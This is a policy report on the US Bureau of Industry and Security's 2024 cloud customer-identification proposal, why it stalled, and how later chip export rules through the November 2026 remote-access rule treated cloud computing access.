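BIS's cost estimate covers seven tasks but not lost business. Losing 0.03 percent of a $600 billion market would reduce revenue by $180 million, which is more than the high estimate of compliance costs. Lost revenue is not the same as lost profit, and the $600 billion includes sales to American customers and sales by foreign providers. Even so, a small change in where foreigners bought computing could have cost the industry more than compliance.

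Friedman reported a warning from Amazon Web Services about customers leaving for foreign clouds or their own machines. The warning has some merit, because American investigators have less reach over a foreign host, and a company running its own server may have nobody watching for intruders. But someone who rents a small server for a month is unlikely to buy one instead. Large organizations that already run some of their own machines are more likely to make that move.

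Delay is the simplest reason a customer might leave. ITIF argued that checking documents by hand would slow sign-up and make American clouds less attractive. A customer who wants an ordinary server can rent a similar one from a host in Germany or France within minutes. But a company that has built its products around one provider's databases and tools would find moving them far more work than sending in ownership documents. Identity checks would therefore probably have driven away mostly new and small customers, some of whom would have grown into large ones.

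Free services were also at risk. CCIA wrote that providers offer free or cheap protection against flooding attacks, and free certificates for encrypting traffic between websites and their visitors. Small businesses and civil-society groups use both. A provider earns little or nothing directly from such a customer, so even a $39 check could make the service too expensive to offer. If 100,000 foreigners signed up in a year, the checks would cost $3.9 million. Whether the rule covered these services depended on its disputed definition of IaaS. BIS could have protected them by exempting free security products.

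Foreign resellers might also have steered customers away from American providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security left these resellers' compliance costs out of its estimate because companies abroad would bear them. But a distributor in Singapore that needed a customer identification program to sell access to American servers, and not to Chinese ones, would have had a reason to recommend the Chinese servers.

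### Competition from China

The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* argues that higher costs for American firms would help Huawei and Alibaba, which it calls the largest IaaS providers after the American ones. The council, whose more than 270 members include cloud providers and their customers, expects the effect to be strongest in emerging markets, where Chinese firms benefit from their government's export policies and buyers worry less about foreign data collection.

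That last point weakens part of its case. If buyers in those markets care little about foreign governments collecting data, American identity records shouldn't bother them much either. Price and convenience would still matter, so the argument depends on how much the checks would have cost. Chinese law also requires network companies to verify users' identities, though Huawei and Alibaba may not apply equally strict checks to every customer abroad.

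Fortune (2024) reported that American cloud companies worried about restrictions that allied countries did not match. Similar rules in Europe and Japan would have removed the advantage of switching to a provider there, but customers could still have switched to Chinese providers, and agreeing on the rules could have taken years. Neither CCIA nor the US-China Business Council estimated how many customers would leave.

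### Special measures

The special measures in section 7.307 were more worrying for exporters than the identity checks. An honest customer could pass an identity check with some inconvenience, but the Secretary of Commerce could have used the special measures against a whole country as well as against individual hackers.

The Secretary could have opened an investigation independently or after a referral from another agency or a provider. After consulting other departments, the Secretary would have issued an unclassified explanation. Section 7.307 gave affected customers no hearing or appeal.

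The proposal would have let the Secretary act against a country with "any significant number" of people involved in such abuse, but it gave neither a number nor a rate. If one account in 10,000 is abusive, a country with two million accounts has 200 abusive ones, while a country with 20,000 has two. A large, friendly country could therefore have met the test more easily than a small, hostile one. The Secretary would also have considered whether the country was a source of attacks and whether it helped American investigators, which would probably have protected most allies.

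The proposal was inconsistent about how much warning customers would get. According to the preamble, a measure would take effect 30 days after publication. Under section 7.307, the Secretary would impose it immediately, but providers would not have to act for 180 days. A measure would expire after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it, so under the 180-day provision the first measure would bind providers for only 185 days. A bank running its payment system on an American cloud might be able to move it safely in six months but not in one.

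Even an unlikely ban could worry a customer. Suppose a hospital group abroad sees a 1 percent chance each year of losing its account, and an emergency move would cost $20 million. The expected cost is $200,000 a year, which might make a slightly more expensive local provider the better choice. This risk would have been greatest in countries with poor relations with the United States, where American providers were also competing with Chinese ones.

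In 2021, ITIF called special measures particularly problematic. In its later filing, it suggested that the Secretary could delay the measures indefinitely, because the order required the Secretary to weigh harm to legitimate business. A delay would have helped in practice, but customers signing long contracts would still have known that a future Secretary could impose the measures.

Measures against individuals changed less, since the Treasury Department could already sanction foreign hackers. The power to restrict whole jurisdictions was the greater threat to sales. Executive Order 13984 required BIS to propose that power, but BIS could have defined "significant number" as a rate of abuse. BIS could also have promised to try stricter checks before a ban and to let verified customers keep their accounts.

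### Other reasons to avoid American clouds

European distrust of American cloud companies predates the proposed rule. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) traced much of it to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law under which American authorities can use legal process to obtain data that American companies hold abroad. France's SecNumCloud program, which certifies cloud services as trustworthy, in effect excludes American firms. ITIF feared that the reports on AI training would add to this distrust, as the CLOUD Act had, and give European governments another reason to favor local companies.

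Mexico's 2018 financial technology law is a weaker example because it predates both executive orders, so identity checks cannot have caused it. The law requires some payment companies to have access to cloud providers from more than one legal jurisdiction. The US-China Business Council cited it as evidence that foreign governments were already responding to concerns about control of their data.

Events in 2025 also suggest that the main concerns are government access and the fear of losing service. In May, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court as a whole. In June, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. Neither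 case involved customer identity checks, and providers were not carrying out the proposed checks at the time.

Fears about sanctions and government access had not yet shifted much of the European cloud market. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in July 2025 that European providers had about 15 percent of that market, the same as in 2022 and down from 29 percent in 2017. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 70 percent. Identity checks alone would therefore probably not have caused a mass departure of customers. However, market shares can change slowly because contracts last for years and moving is expensive, so the figures don't rule out later losses.

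The competitiveness objection is therefore stronger against some parts of the proposal than others. Special measures would have added to the fear of losing service, and the AI reports would have given the US government information about foreign customers without a court order. European buyers already had similar reasons to look elsewhere. Records from the identity checks would have stayed with the provider until investigators used legal process to obtain them, so the main commercial drawbacks of the checks would have been delay and expense. The checks could still have damaged trust, as CCIA and ten other associations warned, if customers believed providers were collecting the records for the police.

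Providers could have measured the effect of delay. Some already asked for identity documents from customers they suspected, so they could have counted how many then gave up, although honest new customers may behave differently. A better test would have been to ask a random sample of new foreign customers for documents, then compare the share who completed sign-up and their later spending with the same figures for new foreign customers who were not asked.

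## What became of the proposal and how later rules treated cloud access

The Bureau of Industry and Security appears never to have finalized the proposed rule, so no American cloud company had to follow it. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. In November 2026 his administration restricted Chinese companies' access to rented AI chips, but it used export controls on the chips.

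### A proposal without a final rule

The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews drafts of important rules before agencies publish them, cleared the cloud proposal on 19 January 2024, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Cyber-Enabled Activities NPRM* (2024). The blog says BIS submitted the draft on 16 August 2024, which must be a mistake for 2023. If so, BIS submitted the draft two months before President Biden signed Order 14110 and added the AI reporting requirement during the review. That would help explain why the two halves of the proposal fit together so badly.

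A final rule would normally have gone through the same office and then been published in the Federal Register, but there is no sign that this happened. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists the text as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In February 2026, a website that matches proposed rules with final ones had no match for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposal. Neither record is official, but a final rule would have been hard to miss because it would have bound every American web host. BIS does not seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal either.

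An agency can leave a proposed rule pending for years. Order 13984 told Commerce to propose rules within 180 days but set no deadline for finalizing them. BIS took three years to publish its proposal, but by doing so it arguably did what the order required.

### What the revocation removed

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered agencies to review their actions under it and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his policy of promoting American AI.

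The requirement to report AI training lost its legal basis because it came from Executive Order 14110, as the Bureau of Industry and Security had noted in a press release. Commerce could have tried to base the requirement on Executive Order 13984 alone, but that order does not mention AI training.

The customer identification program, the exemption for anti-abuse programs and the special measures all rested on Order 13984, so they kept their legal basis. It is less clear whether the duty to supervise foreign resellers did, because Order 14110 had set out that duty in detail, while Order 13984 mentions sub-lessees only in passing.

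Executive Order 13984 still seems to be in force. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* contains a 2025 presidential message that lists the order among the amendments to the national emergency declared over hacking in 2015. Trump issued the order himself, so his second administration could have finished the identity checks without adopting any of Biden's measures.

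### The AI diffusion rule

On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a much larger rule on AI chips, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted buyers. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. A foreign company that trained such a model on American servers could have needed a license to transfer the weights to its home country.

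According to the law firm Miller Chevalier, the rule was also meant to limit China's access to computing power in offshore data centers. For example, under one exception, a chip buyer in one of 18 allied countries and territories had to certify that it would not transfer the chips elsewhere. The law firm Hogan Lovells says this promise also covered renting them out as IaaS. For large orders, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.

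BIS defined a large order by total processing performance (TPP), its standard measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. For orders above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the certificate went to BIS.

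The exporter therefore had to obtain a promise from the buyer, who was responsible for what its cloud customers did. Nobody had to send BIS a list of those customers. A second rule, published a day later, introduced a "Know Your Customer" form, but it applied to the companies that design and manufacture chips.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it. But the law firm Pillsbury concluded from a decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the rule remained legally in effect because a press release could not suspend it.

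The replacement took a long time. BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required American approval to export AI chips to any country. An administration official called the discussions preliminary.

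### Guidance in 2025 and licenses for China in 2026

When BIS abandoned the diffusion rule, it published guidance on cloud customers who train AI models. It warned that a company might need a license to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train a model for a Chinese customer and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who knowingly supported such training could need a license too. BIS listed warning signs and recommended checks on data centers, but it did not require providers to identify every customer or file reports.

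This guidance covered much less than the 2024 proposal. A cloud company that knew nothing about a customer's military connections had no new duty, and the customers of most concern were unlikely to disclose those connections.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on direct sales of some chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. One condition is that the Chinese buyer screen its customers, which matters if it rents the chips out. American officials would depend on the buyer to do this properly, much as they would have depended on foreign resellers under the 2024 proposal.

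### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the rule that comes closest to the aim of the 2024 AI reports. It took effect three days later. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China.

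Until then, Chinese companies could lawfully rent many chips they were barred from buying. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the new rule narrows this position but does not entirely overturn it. BIS attached the restriction to the chip, which does cross a border, so it did not have to call a rental an export.

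The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how to count the chips. Suppose a data center in Malaysia rents 500 H100s to a company from Shenzhen. That comes to 7.9 million TPP, so the operator needs no license under this provision. If the customer rents 300 more, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs a license, even though nothing has crossed a border since the chips arrived. The requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, including a company that had no part in the original export.

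The threshold is far lower than the one in Order 14110. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, while the order's threshold for clusters was 10^20, 133 times as high. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster at the new threshold would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The new rule therefore covers many customers who would not have appeared in the AI reports, but only if they are connected to the listed countries.

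Operators must add up the chips in "linked" data centers, meaning facilities networked to share work and data as a single unit. This makes it harder to avoid the limit by spreading a job over several buildings, but a customer could still rent from unrelated companies. A customer renting 750 H100s at each of ten data centers run by different companies would stay below 12 million TPP at each site and could perform about 9 × 10^25 operations in a year. If the customer connected the ten sites for a single training run, they might count as linked, but each operator would have to find out about the other nine.

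BIS also leaves unclear how to count several Chinese customers at one data center, because it refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Ten unrelated customers with 100 H100s each would be well below the threshold individually but above it together.

BIS covered resellers by including "direct or indirect" access. A data center that sells its whole capacity to a distributor in Singapore cannot simply record the distributor as its customer if it knows the distributor serves a company in Beijing. This "knowledge" standard comes from export law, and BIS had also used it in the 2024 proposal. Data centers and exporters must also investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

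Data centers that were already providing this much power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports. These are due monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The reports cover chip shipments, not model training by customers.

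The 2026 rule concerns chips in foreign data centers, so it leaves a large gap: it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to verify that customer and to report a sufficiently large training run. The 2026 rule does cover foreign cloud companies in Malaysia or Brazil, which the 2024 proposal would not have covered unless they resold American service.

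### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce explicit power to control foreigners' use of restricted chips over a network. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, but the bill does not seem to have become law. Under the bill, no one would have to check customers unless Commerce wrote rules requiring it. Those rules could cover chips inside the United States, which would close the gap in the November rule.

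Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to do so. That fits the Center for Democracy & Technology's argument in 2024 that federal law prevented cloud companies from giving the government customer records without legal process. If companies need a new law to volunteer this information, Commerce would have had trouble requiring it by regulation.

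| Measure | Who checks whom | Trigger | Are resellers covered? | Reports to the government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 proposal (not finalized) | US cloud providers check foreign customers and their owners | Opening an account; for AI reports, training a covered model | Yes, foreign resellers need their own programs | Yearly certificates; AI training reports |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Exporters obtain a promise from chip buyers | Shipping chips under the exception for allied countries | Through the buyer's promise, which covers IaaS | Buyer's certificate above 253 million TPP |
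| BIS guidance, May 2025 | Exporters and US persons look into suspicious users | Knowledge of AI training for weapons or military intelligence | Foreign cloud providers, if the exporter knows | License applications only |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Chinese buyers screen their customers | Applying to export these chips to China or Macau | Through the buyer's screening | License applications |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Exporters and overseas data centers check users and their owners | Knowledge of more than 12 million TPP for companies from listed countries | Yes, through "indirect" access | License applications; monthly reports on some chip shipments |
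| Remote Access Security Act (bill) | Commerce would decide | Commerce would decide | Commerce would decide | Commerce would decide |
| Cloud Security Act (bill) | No duty to check | A provider suspects misuse | No specific duty | Voluntary |

### How industry responded

Cloud companies fought the diffusion rule harder than they had fought the 2024 proposal, because the diffusion rule limited how many chips they could install abroad. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, wrote in January 2025 that it would be among the most destructive rules ever to hit the American technology industry and would give much of the world market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to remove the limits on countries such as Poland and India but supported security standards for data centers. Microsoft had taken a similar position on identity checks in 2024, asking BIS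 to narrow them.

The November 2026 rule is too recent for a comparable record. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, and the main reactions so far come from politicians and lawyers. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Morrison Foerster suggested that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. The firm also called BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable", which is understandable given the agency's advice in 2009 and 2014.

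Several requests from the 2024 comments appear in the new rule. The joint letter from eleven associations had suggested limiting the AI reports to countries of concern, and the rule covers only customers connected to such countries. BSA had wanted a separate AI rule with a defined amount of computing power. BIS has now issued one, but BSA had in mind an amount like 10^26 operations, which would affect far fewer customers.

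The complaint that providers cannot see what their customers are doing is now weaker, because a data center operator knows how many chips it has rented to a customer and can usually find out where a company is headquartered without looking at any code. But an operator that relies on the exemption for recommendation systems still has to know that 2,000 chips are choosing videos for an app, not training a language model. Identifying a customer's ultimate parent can also be as hard as identifying the beneficial owners in the 2024 proposal, particularly when the customer comes through a reseller.

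Privacy, which was central to the dispute over the AI reports, matters less here because data centers don't have to automatically notify BIS about their customers. A license application would have to identify the customer, but a customer who wants the service has a good reason to consent.

The argument about competition has changed the most. In 2024, American providers could argue that a customer unwilling to show a passport would rent from a foreign company instead. The new rule applies wherever American chips are used, so a Malaysian company with Nvidia hardware must also obey it, and it gives American firms easier access to chips in five countries. Customers can still turn to clouds that run on Chinese chips, and the associations will probably say so in their comments.

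These similarities don't show that the 2024 comments influenced the new rule. BIS had used lists of countries and measures of chip performance in its AI export controls since October 2022, so it already had a model to follow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The people who drafted it may never have read the 2024 comments.

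BIS also avoided much of the earlier legal dispute by using a different statute. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to act without prior notice and comment. That law exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review. i2Coalition had objected in 2024 that BIS planned to set the AI threshold without asking the public. In 2026 BIS made the threshold public, but people could comment on it only after the rule took effect.

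### Why the 2024 proposal stalled

Trump revoked the order that required the AI reports, which is enough to explain why they ended. But BIS had almost nine months between the close of comments and his inauguration to finish the rule, and the change of administration cannot explain why it didn't.

BIS could issue rules quickly. It proposed restrictions on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars in September 2024 and issued the final rule in January 2025, less than four months later. It had proposed the cloud rule eight months before the car rule but still had not finalized it by then. The critical comments may be why. BIS would have had to answer nearly 500 filings, some of which raised serious legal problems, and the argument about customer records would have required it to redesign the AI reports.

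The cloud project had been slow from the start. BIS took 27 months after the first comment period closed to issue the 2024 proposal, though it had received only twenty-one comments. At the same pace, a final rule would have arrived in late July 2026 even without objections. BIS was also writing the diffusion rule during the second half of 2024, which probably occupied some of the same experts. BIS has not publicly attributed the delay to the comments.

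What happened to the identity checks after January 2025 is harder to explain. Trump froze new rules on his first day. He soon ordered agencies to cut ten regulations for each one they added, but exempted national security rules. His administration was also willing to burden cloud companies, as the November 2026 rule showed. It may have agreed with the industry that identity checks would not stop hackers, or cared more about China's access to chips.

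The political pressure in 2026 was about chips. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the measure could help the department answer its critics. The article appeared while officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had passed Nvidia chips to China. BIS faced no comparable pressure to return to the customer identification proposal. It has left that proposal open, so it has not had to give the reasons that a formal withdrawal notice would ordinarily include.
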